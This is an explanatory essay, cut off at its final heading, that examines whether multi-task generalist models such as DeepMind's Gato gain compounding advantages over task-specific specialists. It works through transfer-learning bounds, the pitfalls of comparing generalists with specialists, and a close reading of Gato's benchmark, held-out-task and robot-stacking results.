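# Whether multi-task generalist models gain compounding advantages over task-specific models

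## What would a compounding advantage be?

To build a machine-learning system that handles many tasks, researchers can train one neural network on all of them together or a separate network for each. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. If training on more tasks makes a network better at each one, and continues to do so as tasks are added, then whoever trains the broadest model should end up ahead of everyone who builds for a single purpose. Otherwise, single-purpose systems remain competitive.

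### Generalists, specialists and general algorithms

A generalist model is one network with one set of weights that performs many different tasks. The usual example is DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). Gato uses the same 1.2 billion weights to play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes the aim in similar terms, as a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns high reward across diverse environments and tasks.

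A specialist model is a network trained for one task or one domain. Gato's Atari data came from the recorded play of specialist agents, each trained on a single game. Reed and colleagues also use the word for a network they trained only on 51 Atari games. That network is a specialist compared with Gato but looks like a generalist compared with an agent that plays only Breakout, so the word means little until someone names the task or domain.

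A general algorithm differs from a generalist model in that it is a training method that works on many tasks with the same settings but produces separate weights for each. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied to more than 150 tasks in eight domains without changing its configuration. The network that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft does not play Atari, which requires training a new network with the same method. A general algorithm's success is evidence that the method works on many tasks, but not that learning one task helps with another.

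### How the networks learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training shifts its policy towards actions that bring more total reward over time. Nobody has to show the agent what to do, but it may need an enormous number of attempts.

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of an expert, human or machine, to predict what the expert did next. Gato learned its control tasks this way. The method avoids the long search but requires an existing expert, and the learner tends to end up near that expert's level.

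Pretraining is a long first phase of training on broad data, before anyone has chosen a specific use for the model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller amount of data from one task. The two are usually combined, which blurs the line between generalists and specialists, because many of today's specialists are fine-tuned from pretrained generalists.

When one network learns several tasks, training on each task changes weights that the others use. Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on performance at another, and it is positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. Interference is the harm tasks do to one another when they share weights during training. Both depend partly on the network's capacity, or how much it can represent, which researchers usually measure by counting parameters.

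### Where the expectation came from

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress stalled. The breakthrough came from people who relied on search and learning and used more computation. Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation outperform the alternatives in the long run, by a large margin.

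Reed and colleagues cite this essay when they write that generic models have historically tended to overtake specialised approaches "eventually". This stretches Sutton's point. He contrasts general methods with built-in human knowledge, and the winners in his examples were mostly specialists in the sense used here. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, for example, played only chess. One can accept the whole essay and still expect the best chess program, speech recogniser and robot controller to be three separate networks, each trained by the same general method. The claim is also hard to test, because without a date or a budget for "eventually", no specialist victory can count against it.

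### Four claims

Talk of a generalist's advantage can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is *parity*, meaning that one network does as well as the specialists it replaces. To confirm it, a study would have to show that the generalist matches well-trained specialists on each task, not only on average. A shortfall that persisted as the network grew would count against it. Parity would be useful, since one network is easier to maintain than a hundred, but it doesn't imply shared learning, because a large enough network could in principle hold a hundred specialists in separate parts.

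*Positive transfer* is the claim that the generalist beats specialists because of the other tasks it has learned. The decisive experiment removes only those other tasks. If the score on the remaining task falls, transfer was real. If a specialist with the same data for that task catches up when its network is as large and its training as careful, the generalist's lead came from network size or training effort. In a variant, researchers keep some tasks out of training and use them only to test what carries over. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, then compared networks pretrained on all the training data, on data from the same domain only, on text and images only, and on nothing.

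A third claim, *growth with diversity*, is that the benefit keeps rising as the training set grows from one task to ten to a hundred and the tasks become less alike. If the benefit levels off or falls, the claim is false, at least over the range measured. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) ran a good example of such a test in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They gave a pretrained generalist robot model further reinforcement learning on between 1 and 144 simulated object-lifting tasks, and scored trained and held-out tasks separately. Each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones, and the starting model succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, so the larger sets were not simply easier.

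Networks trained for a single task did slightly better on the tasks they had practised, but networks trained on many tasks did better on held-out tasks. Practising one task tended to damage performance with unfamiliar objects, whereas practising many raised success above the starting model by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 with new objects. The large gains came mainly from methods that train a critic, a second network that estimates how good an action is. Every task brought its own 200 practice attempts, so the 144-task run had 144 times the experience of the single-task run, and the main curve doesn't show whether the gains came from variety or from more practice. A further experiment gives some evidence that the kind of variety matters, not just the quantity of practice. Adding new objects improved results on both unseen objects and unseen scenes, while adding new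 scenes for one object did little for unseen objects. The held-out gains did not appear on a second benchmark, LIBERO, where the tasks differ much more from one another.

These results also show that each claim doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. A generalist can lose narrowly on every task that has a specialist and still be the better choice for a task nobody has trained on yet.

The strongest claim is that the advantage *compounds*, meaning that the lead sustains its own growth because each task learned lets the model learn later ones with fewer resources or perform them better. *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance* (2017) traces the idea of a lifelong learner to Sebastian Thrun's 1996 work. Such a learner meets tasks one after another and must learn each new one quickly by building on the earlier ones. However, a system can meet this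 specification without gaining a compounding advantage.

Suppose a specialist needs 100 hours of robot data for any task, and a generalist that already knows ten tasks needs only 50 hours for each new one. If the generalist always needs 50 hours, it has a big but constant advantage of two to one. For the advantage to compound, the hours needed per new task must keep falling. Let *c*(*n*) be the hours of data needed to add one more task when the model already knows *n*, and *B* the hours of data available each year, so that the model gains *B*/*c*(*n*) tasks a year. If *c*(*n*) falls in inverse proportion to *n*, from 50 hours at ten tasks to 5 hours at a hundred and half an hour at a thousand, then the number of new tasks per year is proportional to the number already learned, which is exponential growth. If *c*(*n*) falls more slowly, growth accelerates more slowly. If *c*(*n*) reaches a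 floor, the compounding stops and the generalist's advantage becomes a fixed ratio.

Testing for a compounding advantage would mean repeatedly measuring the resources needed to learn the next task as tasks accumulate, and looking for a decline that shows no sign of levelling off. Even such a decline would not quite establish a lead over specialists, because if anyone can fine-tune the generalist into a specialist, the specialist also benefits from the generalist's breadth.

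### What a fair comparison holds equal

A generalist network of 1 billion parameters has a hundredth of the total parameters of 100 specialists of the same size. If it performs worse than they do, the cause could be interference between tasks or its smaller share of parameters per task. Shrinking the specialists to 10 million parameters each makes the totals equal, but each specialist may then be too small for its task.

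The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on up to five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges, and compared each shared network with two sets of specialists. In one set, each specialist could use as much computation per image as the whole shared network, while in the other, the specialists split that amount between them. The figures below give the shared network's average loss (a measure of its error) relative to each set, for the smaller of the two network designs tested.

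| Tasks in the shared network | Against full-size specialists | Against specialists splitting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

The same five-task network is 19% worse or marginally better, depending on the baseline. The middle column is the right comparison for someone who wants the best possible depth estimates, and the right-hand column is the right one for an engineer who must run all five tasks on one car's computer. In the right-hand column, the benefit almost vanishes at the fifth task, so it does not grow steadily with task diversity.

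A comparison between a generalist and a set of specialists can't hold total parameters, data and training computation equal all at once. The computation needed to train an ordinary network is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the examples it processes. If 100 specialists are each as large as the generalist and each train on a hundredth of its data, their total training computation matches the generalist's, but they have a hundred times as many parameters in total. If they are shrunk until their total parameters match, they use a hundredth of the computation on the same data. A careful study therefore reports more than one comparison and specifies which quantities are held equal in each.

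The obvious quantities to match when comparing a generalist with specialists are total compute, data per task and parameters. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a study of robot hands, matched the number of training updates. Ten specialists, one per object, had 1,000 updates each, and a joint reinforcement-learning run had 10,000. A second generalist, trained to imitate the specialists' successes, reached 68.3% success, 26 points below the specialists. That gap is hard to interpret because the specialists had privileged information about the state of the scene and human reference motions, while the imitator had only the sensor readings available to a deployed robot. The joint run had the same inputs as the specialists but reached only 56.0%, so a difference in inputs cannot explain its shortfall. Limited capacity might, since the joint network had the same settings as each specialist.

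Tuning effort is harder to measure. Researchers adjust settings such as learning rates and network widths, and they tend to take more trouble over their own method than over its rivals. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compares several multi-task designs under common training settings, with a plain network widened until it had about as many parameters as the more elaborate ones. The plain network matched or beat them on a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. All the networks were multi-task, so the experiment does not test specialists directly, but it shows how easily the benefits of size can be mistaken for those of design. Using the same settings also does not fully equalize tuning, because a setting that suits one design may handicap another.

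Comparisons should also account for earlier training. *Model of Models* (2026), which compares ways to adapt a model to new tasks, holds the network design and number of examples constant but acknowledges that the number of tasks each learner has already met may still differ. In the experiment by Korniak and colleagues, the single-task experts and the multi-task networks started from the same pretrained generalist, so the comparison isolates the last phase of training and does not measure the benefit of pretraining. The experiment did find that, with equal data, one run over 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs to reach similar performance.

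### Reading the scores

Raw scores from different tasks cannot be averaged sensibly, because a good score in one Atari game is a hopeless one in another. Researchers therefore rescale them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual formula for a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ |human score − random score|

A score of 0 is no better than pressing buttons at random, 1 (or 100%) matches the human reference, and a negative score is worse than random. The human reference scores come from professional game testers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average scores of 1.7 for a random player and 30.5 for the human in Breakout, and 24.9 and 69,571.3 in Private Eye.

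Suppose an agent scores 300 in Breakout and 1,000 in Private Eye. Its normalised scores are about 1,036% and 1.4%. The mean, about 519%, suggests superhuman performance, even though the agent has made almost no progress in Private Eye. Some researchers cap each score at 100% before averaging, which lowers this agent's mean to about 51%. Others report the median over all games so that one very high score cannot dominate. However, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can raise the median by tuning for the games whose scores fall near the middle.

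To compare generalists with specialists, it is more informative to score agents relative to an expert than to a human. Reed and colleagues set 0% at random play and 100% at the best sustained performance of the specialist that produced the training data for each task. For example, an agent that scores 59.3 points in Breakout is at 200% on the human scale, but at about 14% on the expert scale if the specialist scores 400.

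## Why should training on one task help with another, and by how much?

Suppose an engineer trains one network to tell the letter A from all other characters, and a second to do the same for B. Both networks have to handle handwriting that varies in slant, size and position. A processing stage that corrects for these differences would help with every character, and a network that already had this stage would have little left to learn about B.

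Theories of transfer generalise this example by splitting a predictor into two parts. A *representation*, the same for every task, turns the raw input into a short list of useful features, and a small task-specific part turns those features into an answer. Data from every task help to determine the representation, but only data about B can determine B's task-specific part. These theories give the amount of data each part needs.

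### Cheaper per task, down to a minimum

Standard learning theory takes as given a learner's *hypothesis space*, the set of functions it can choose from. A large space probably contains a good solution, but the learner needs many examples to find it. A few examples are enough in a small space, provided it contains a good solution. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011; first published in a journal in 2000), Baxter asked whether a learner could find a suitable space by sampling several tasks from an *environment*, a probability distribution over related tasks. The question makes sense only for several tasks because, as Baxter explains in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), the ideal space for a single task contains only the solution, so finding the space is the same as solving the task.

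Baxter proved that, for features computed by a neural network, the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than *a* + *b*/*T*, ignoring constant factors. Here *T* is the number of tasks, *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and *b* measures the complexity of the set of features the learner must choose from. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1,000, a single task needs 1,010 examples, ten tasks need 110 each, and a hundred tasks need 20 each. Each task needs fewer examples as tasks are added, but never fewer than 10, and the total rises from 1,010 for one task to 2,000 for a hundred. For features that take only the values 0 and 1, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form, so in that case a better proof could not remove the minimum.

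These figures concern tasks in the training set. Transfer to a task outside it is harder, as *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) shows. With *n* examples of each of *T* training tasks, the part of the paper's error bound that comes from learning the representation typically shrinks as 1/√(*nT*) on those tasks, so extra examples and extra tasks help equally. On a new task from the same environment, it shrinks only as 1/√*T*, because even a million examples of each of five tasks are a sample of only five tasks. In the extreme case where every task consists of one input with one correct answer, further examples of a task repeat the first, and only new tasks add information.

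Maurer and colleagues also work out when sharing features between tasks doesn't help. With linear features and an unlimited supply of tasks, their error bound is √(*K*/*d*) times the usual bound for learning each task separately, where *K* is the number of shared features and *d* is roughly the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. With ten features and 1,000 directions, the bound is a tenth as large. If the inputs vary in only about ten directions, the representation has nothing to discard and joint training wastes computation.

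### A bound for new tasks

Researchers often have a few tasks with a great deal of data each, and a guarantee that improves only with the number of tasks does not explain why transfer works for them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, dropped the environment and assumed instead that inputs follow the same distribution in every task and that the training tasks are diverse, in a sense defined below. Under these assumptions, the error on a new task falls with all *nT* training examples. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is

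error on the new task ≲ (1/*v*) · √((C_H + *T*·C_F) / (*nT*)) + √(C_F / *m*)

- The error is the excess over the best possible predictor for the task.
- C_H is the complexity of the set of possible representations. For many models it is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in the shared part.
- C_F is the same measure for the task-specific part.
- *T* is the number of training tasks and *n* the number of examples of each.
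- *m* is the number of examples of the new task.
- *v* is the diversity of the training tasks. Higher is better.

The first term is the error that an imperfect representation causes on the new task. Its numerator covers the one representation and *T* task-specific parts that training must learn from *nT* examples. Dividing the numerator by *T* gives C_F + C_H/*T*, which is Baxter's formula again. The second term is the error from learning the new task's own part. *v* divides only the first term because diversity affects only what the learner can find out about the representation. In the full theorem, C_H and C_F contribute separate terms, √(C_H/(*nT*)) and √(C_F/*n*), and merging them changes the sum by a factor of at most √2.

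A learner that ignores the earlier tasks has to learn both parts from the new task's data, so its bound is √((C_H + C_F)/*m*). If C_H = 1,000, C_F = 10 and *n* = *m* = 1,000, the bound for learning from scratch is 1.00, and the bounds for transfer are as follows.

| Training tasks | *v* = 1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.11 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
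| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

In the *v* = 1 column, most of the drop in the bound comes from the first ten tasks. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 lowers the bound by only 0.04, because it is approaching a floor of √(C_F/*n*) + √(C_F/*m*) = 0.20. More examples of each training task would shrink half of that floor, but the other half depends only on examples of the new task.

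The generalist's advantage does not compound under this bound. Suppose the target error is 0.30, with *v* = 1. A model trained from scratch needs about 11,200 examples of the new task for the bound to reach that target. A generalist needs about 400 after 100 training tasks, about 260 after 1,000, and about 250 after 10,000, where the number levels off. The generalist ends up with a large but fixed advantage of about 45 to one. Unlimited data on every training task would raise the ratio only to 101, or 1 + C_H/C_F.

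With enough data on the new task, learning from scratch has the better bound. After 100 training tasks with *v* = 1, the first term stays at 0.14 however many new examples arrive, while the bound for learning from scratch keeps falling towards zero. The two cross at about 41,000 examples. The reversal is partly an artefact of Tripuraneni and colleagues freezing the representation before the new task begins, whereas a practitioner with that much data would fine-tune it. They leave fine-tuning to future work. Still, the theory implies that transfer helps mainly on tasks with little data of their own.

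### What makes tasks diverse

With *v* = 0.1, the bound never falls below 1.00, the value for learning from scratch, even after 10,000 tasks. A low *v* means the training tasks leave part of the representation untested. Suppose new tasks may depend on an object's shape or its colour, but every training task depends on shape alone. A representation that discards colour then performs perfectly in training and fails on the first task about colour.

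Formally, the training tasks have diversity *v* if, for every candidate representation, the extra error on the worst new task is at most the average extra error on the training tasks divided by *v*, plus a small allowance. Both errors assume the best task-specific part for each task. When *v* is near 1, a representation that does well in training cannot do much worse on a new task, but when *v* is near 0, it may do well in training and still do badly on a new one.

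If the task-specific parts are linear, each task amounts to a list of weights on the features, and *v* depends on how well these lists together cover all the features. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each uses either shape or colour with a weight of 1. If half of them use colour, *v* is 0.5, up to a constant. If only one does, *v* is 0.01. Adding 900 more shape tasks then lowers *v* to 0.001, which weakens the guarantee for new tasks even though the colour data are still there. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of diversity. Korniak and colleagues found that practice in new scenes with a single object helped little with unseen objects, which is what one would expect when *v* is low.

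The linear case also shows that *v* = 1 is optimistic. With fewer tasks than features, some combination of features goes unused, so *v* is zero and there is no guarantee. If each list of weights, treated as a vector, has length 1, *v* cannot exceed one divided by the number of features, again up to a constant. With ten features, even a perfectly varied set of tasks would fall near the right-hand column of the table. More data can make up for this, but offsetting a tenfold drop in *v* takes a hundredfold increase in *n*.

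Tripuraneni and colleagues apply the bound to logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, with *d* inputs that a shared representation reduces to *r* features. With abundant training data, the error on a new task with *m* examples scales as √(*r*/*m*), compared with √(*d*/*m*) from scratch. For 1,000 inputs and ten features, this cuts the error to a tenth, or the data needed for the same error to a hundredth. However, the guarantee requires each training task to have at least on the order of *d* examples, about as many as it would take to learn that task alone. It therefore covers transfer from data-rich tasks to a data-poor one, but not transfer among many data-poor tasks.

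### When a generalist ties with every specialist

All these results concern learning from limited data. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, instead considers a language model that has already reached the lowest possible loss. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, whose probabilities depend on which of finitely many states the world is in. The model's *encoding* keeps some states apart and merges others, and the model makes the same predictions for merged states. Some loss is unavoidable because the next token may be uncertain even to someone who knows the state. The remainder, the *excess loss*, is zero exactly when the encoding keeps apart every pair of states that the training tasks distinguish.

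If a generalist trained on an equal mixture of tasks has zero excess loss on the mixture, it keeps apart every pair of states that any of the tasks distinguishes. It also has zero excess loss on each task, so no specialist can do better on any of them. A specialist may merge states that only other tasks distinguish. On a task that distinguishes two merged states, the specialist's excess loss is at least the states' combined probability multiplied by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much their next-token predictions differ.

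For example, a model that writes only appointment letters can merge patients with bacterial infections and patients with viral ones, because their letters are identical. In a prescribing task, the next word might be "antibiotics" for the first group and "rest" for the second. If each state has a probability of 0.1 and determines the next word, the divergence is 1 bit, and the letter-writing model loses at least 0.2 bits per prediction on average.

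The "Generalist advantage" theorem is weaker than its name suggests. On a specialist's own task, the generalist can at best tie with an ideal specialist. It wins only on tasks that require distinguishing cases the specialist treats as the same, and the natural comparison there is with a specialist for that task. A full set of ideal specialists, one per task, would match the generalist on every task, so the theorem supports parity but does not address positive transfer.

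A generalist needs enough capacity even to match a specialist. Its network must be able to keep apart all the groups of states that the combined tasks distinguish. Adding tasks can split these groups further but can never merge them, so the requirement never falls. If no network of a given design can meet it, every such network has some excess loss on the mixture. Dalla Riva also shows that if training favours simple encodings, the distinctions most at risk are those that improve prediction least relative to the complexity they add. A specialist of the same size has fewer distinctions to store, so it might keep the ones its task needs and beat the generalist on that task.

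The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed across tasks, which excludes a model fine-tuned separately for each, and that the model makes the best possible use of its encoding. It doesn't guarantee that ordinary training reaches zero excess loss, even if tasks don't interfere with each other. Dalla Riva's experiments, on very small language models, test other parts of the theory. In one, models trained on program code with the brackets removed could not tell valid code from code with scrambled brackets. When the brackets were restored in a tenth of the training code, the models clearly preferred valid code, although no training example was labeled as valid or invalid. This supports the premise that a model retains distinctions its training data use, but it doesn't compare generalists with specialists.

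### Bounds are not forecasts

The error can't exceed its upper bound, but it may be far lower. The figures in the table are useful only for their pattern. One step of Tripuraneni and colleagues' proof has a constant of 4,096. With that constant and the logarithm restored, and the other constants set to 1, the representation term for 100 tasks at *v* = 1 would be about 9,400 instead of 0.14.

Comparing two upper bounds also cannot prove that transfer beats learning from scratch, because learning from scratch may do much better than its own bound. Maurer and colleagues avoid this problem in one artificial case, where a flat boundary divides the inputs into two classes. They compare their upper bound on the error of shared learning with a lower bound on the error of separate learning, for methods that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. By that lower bound, a separate learner with 100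 examples of 1,000-dimensional inputs will, with 95% probability, misclassify at least 28% of new inputs. Shared learning provably does better if there are enough tasks and the number of examples per task is far above the number of shared features but far below the number of dimensions. They consider the number of tasks safe when it is far above *K*²*d*, which for ten features and 1,000 dimensions means far above 100,000. Fewer tasks may well be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

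The most important assumption for generalist models is that a good shared representation exists. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true representation is among those the learner can choose. The main theorems of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues don't require this, but they guarantee only that the learner approaches the best result available with a shared representation. If the tasks have little in common, that result may be poor, and a specialist without that constraint could beat it. We can't tell from any of these theorems whether Atari games and image captions share enough structure to help each other. The 2020 bound also requires inputs from the same distribution in every task, and Gato's mixture of game screens, text and robot camera images violates this. Baxter also warns that his models, which concern learning from labelled examples, have little bearing on reinforcement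 learning.

The floor in the worked example also depends on the division between the shared and task-specific parts staying fixed. The model must learn ten units of complexity specific to each new task, whether it is the second task or the ten-thousandth. If a larger network trained on more varied tasks could move some of those units into the shared part, C_F and the floor would both fall. The theorems neither rule this out nor give any reason to expect it.

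## What did Gato show?

It takes experiments to find out whether Atari games and image captions share enough structure to help each other. In May 2022, Reed and colleagues presented Gato as a test of whether one network could become capable at a large number of tasks and whether it could then learn many more from a little extra data. In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision-making tasks.

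### One sequence for everything

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and like them it predicts the next token in a sequence. Reed and colleagues extended the idea beyond text by converting every kind of data into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of square patches, 16 pixels on each side, in reading order. A small network inside Gato turns each patch into a list of numbers that the transformer can process like any other token.
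- A button press in an Atari game is already a whole number, so it keeps its value, between 0 and 1,023.
- For a continuous quantity, such as the torque (turning force) at a robot's joint, the researchers compress the value into the range from −1 to 1 and divide that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Each step of a game or movement is represented by the agent's observation tokens, a separator, and then its action tokens. Gato learns to predict each text and action token from the tokens before it. The loss leaves out images and other non-text observations, so Gato never has to predict the results of its actions. To control a robot or play a game, Reed and colleagues feed in the latest observation, let the network produce the action one token at a time, convert those tokens back into torques or button presses, and repeat.

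Nothing in the sequence names the task, and two tasks with the same robot and camera can look identical at the start. The researchers therefore usually begin with a prompt, a recording of another agent doing the task successfully. But Gato can take in only 1,024 tokens at once. The stacking robot's two camera images alone use 128 tokens at each moment, so the window holds at most seven moments, or about a third of a second. This was too short for Gato to learn a new task from a prompt. In early trials in unfamiliar environments, prompting gave no significant gain over using no prompt, so Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the model instead.

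The full network has 1.18 billion parameters, which was small for a transformer even in 2022. Reed and colleagues chose this size so that Gato could control a real robot arm, which needs a new action every 0.05 seconds. Even after they shortened the context and had the network produce all the tokens of an action in one step, it took about 0.01 seconds too long. Because Gato uses the same network for every task, the robot's speed requirement also limited the size of the model used for all the other tasks.

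### How varied were the 604 tasks?

About 85% of Gato's training sequences came from control tasks and the rest from text and images. Most of the control data were recordings of reinforcement-learning agents. For each Atari game, for example, Reed and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. They generally kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the agent's best sustained performance.

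Many of Gato's 604 tasks are similar to one another. They include 254 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Another 110 tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of about 30 physics exercises that Reed and colleagues used in four versions, with different inputs or slightly altered bodies. A further 38 use variants of three simulated walking and hopping bodies with some limbs removed. These three families make up two-thirds of the total. The diversity *v* in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound could therefore be much lower for such a collection than one would expect from 604 tasks.

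On the expert scale described earlier, Gato scored above 50% on about 450 of the 604 tasks. The averages differ greatly between domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from physical measurements | 30 | 63.6% |
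| Procgen (randomly generated video games) | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

The 100% mark is also a higher standard in some rows than in others. In BabyAI, the expert is a program that uses hidden information to find optimal solutions, so 93.2% is a strong result. In DeepMind Lab, one agent supplied all the recordings after training on only 18 of the levels. Gato's 91.4% there means it nearly matched an agent that had never practised most of the levels, and a specialist trained on one of them might do considerably better. DeepMind Lab has so many levels that this lenient standard strongly affects the headline figure of 450.

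In Atari, Gato reached the average human score in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled it in 11. Its average of 30.9% on the expert scale is low because the agents it imitated often played far better than people.

One BabyAI result may reflect positive transfer. On BossLevel, the hardest level, Gato succeeded 75% of the time. Two published specialist models had scored 77% and 90% after training on a million demonstrations of that level alone. Reed and colleagues collected only 100,000 demonstrations per level, so Gato had at most a tenth as much data for BossLevel. Training on the other 45 levels, which use the same grid world and similar instruction language, probably compensated for much of the smaller number of BossLevel demonstrations. But Gato's network also differed from the specialists', so data from other levels may not be the whole explanation.

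### The Atari-only network

In the paper's most informative control, Reed and colleagues trained a network with Gato's architecture and size on only the 51 Atari games. It beat the average human in 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. At this size and with this amount of training, adding hundreds of non-Atari tasks did not improve Atari performance. The result does not show that a network should learn only one game, since both networks are multi-task.

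There are at least two possible explanations for the difference, capacity per game and training per game. If each network divided its 1.18 billion parameters equally between its tasks, the Atari-only network would have about 23 million for each game and Gato about 2 million for each task. The Atari-only network also trained only on Atari games, which made up just 9.5% of Gato's training sequences. If the two runs were equally long, it had about ten times as much training per game. Capacity and training per game both increased by roughly the same factor, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Stopping the Atari-only run after a tenth of its steps would have helped to separate them. A result still close to 44 games would have suggested that Gato did worse because its tasks shared a network, and a result close to 23 that it had too little training on each game.

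By a rough count, Gato went through its Atari recordings about 40 times, which makes too little training a somewhat less likely explanation for the gap. Reed and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation. They think the gap suggests that a larger Gato would do better, and note that they deliberately limited its size. That is plausible, but a larger Atari-only network might improve too.

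*A Generalist Agent* also describes a second single-domain network, trained on all 50 tasks in Meta-World. With 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Gato, it nearly solved the domain, succeeding 96.6% of the time on average. This result is not directly comparable with Gato's 87.0% in Meta-World, because Gato's figure is a percentage of the expert's score, not a success rate, and the two networks had different inputs.

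### Four tasks left out of training

Reed and colleagues held out four tasks to test whether broad training helps with new ones: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart (cartpole), a robot-arm assembly task from Meta-World, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. To save computation, they used a network with 364 million parameters. For each task, they compared versions pretrained on all the remaining data, on data from the task's domain only, on text and images only, and not at all. They fine-tuned each version on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task.

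On cartpole and assembly, the network pretrained on all the data did best and the same-domain network came second. The lead was smaller on assembly but held for every number of demonstrations. This is the paper's best evidence of transfer between domains, because the same-domain network is the natural baseline for testing whether breadth helps. Pretraining on text and images alone gave no benefit on cartpole and made the results on assembly worse, so the useful extra data probably came from other control tasks, perhaps other simulations with similar physics.

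On the apple task, the same-domain network already came close to the maximum reward of 19, and adding the rest of the data made no visible difference. This is weak evidence against transfer, since there was almost no room for improvement. Pretraining on text and images did help here compared with no pretraining. Reed and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Lab's scenes look natural enough for the network to reuse what it learned from photographs.

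In the Atari game Boxing, however, the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than all the others, including the one pretrained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the game's unusual appearance, and they cite earlier work in which transfer between Atari games was difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy.

The results are few and mixed. Breadth clearly helped in two cases, made no difference in one where performance was already at the ceiling, and hurt in one. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three different selections of demonstrations, but repeating the pretraining would have been too expensive. They report no statistically significant differences between separately trained models on the subsets of tasks they checked, which makes the small lead on assembly somewhat more credible.

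### Stacking blocks

The robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. In the main test, the blocks had shapes that did not appear in training. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for a specialist model that Lee and colleagues trained in 2021 to imitate successful stacking. Gato made 1,000 attempts, 200 with each of five sets of blocks. Chance can easily shift a success rate by 3 percentage points over that many attempts, so the two models effectively tied. Gato led by 11 points on one set of blocks and did worse than the specialist on others. When the training data included the test shapes, an earlier version of Gato scored 75.6% and the specialist 74.6%. These results suggest that the same network that plays Atari can match a specialist at one task on a real robot.

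Changing the goal produced a more dramatic result. Every stacking recording in Gato's training data showed a red block going onto a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green in 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated demonstrations. The fine-tuned model succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack.

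The gap of almost 60 points shows that pretraining helped, but not that its breadth did. Gato had already been trained on about 400,000 successful stacks, real and simulated, with the same kind of arm. A fair test of breadth would compare Gato with a network pretrained only on those stacks.

Reed and colleagues ran this comparison in an appendix, again with 364-million-parameter networks, on the simulated version of the task with unseen shapes. The network pretrained only on data from the same domain did best overall, ahead of the one pretrained on all the data. After fine-tuning on a single episode, it matched a strong reinforcement-learning baseline trained on 35,000 episodes, and with more episodes it surpassed the baseline. Even a network pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite beat the all-data network, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations. The researchers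 suggest that Gato may not have been using what it learned from text when it adapted to robotics.

### Storage or transfer?

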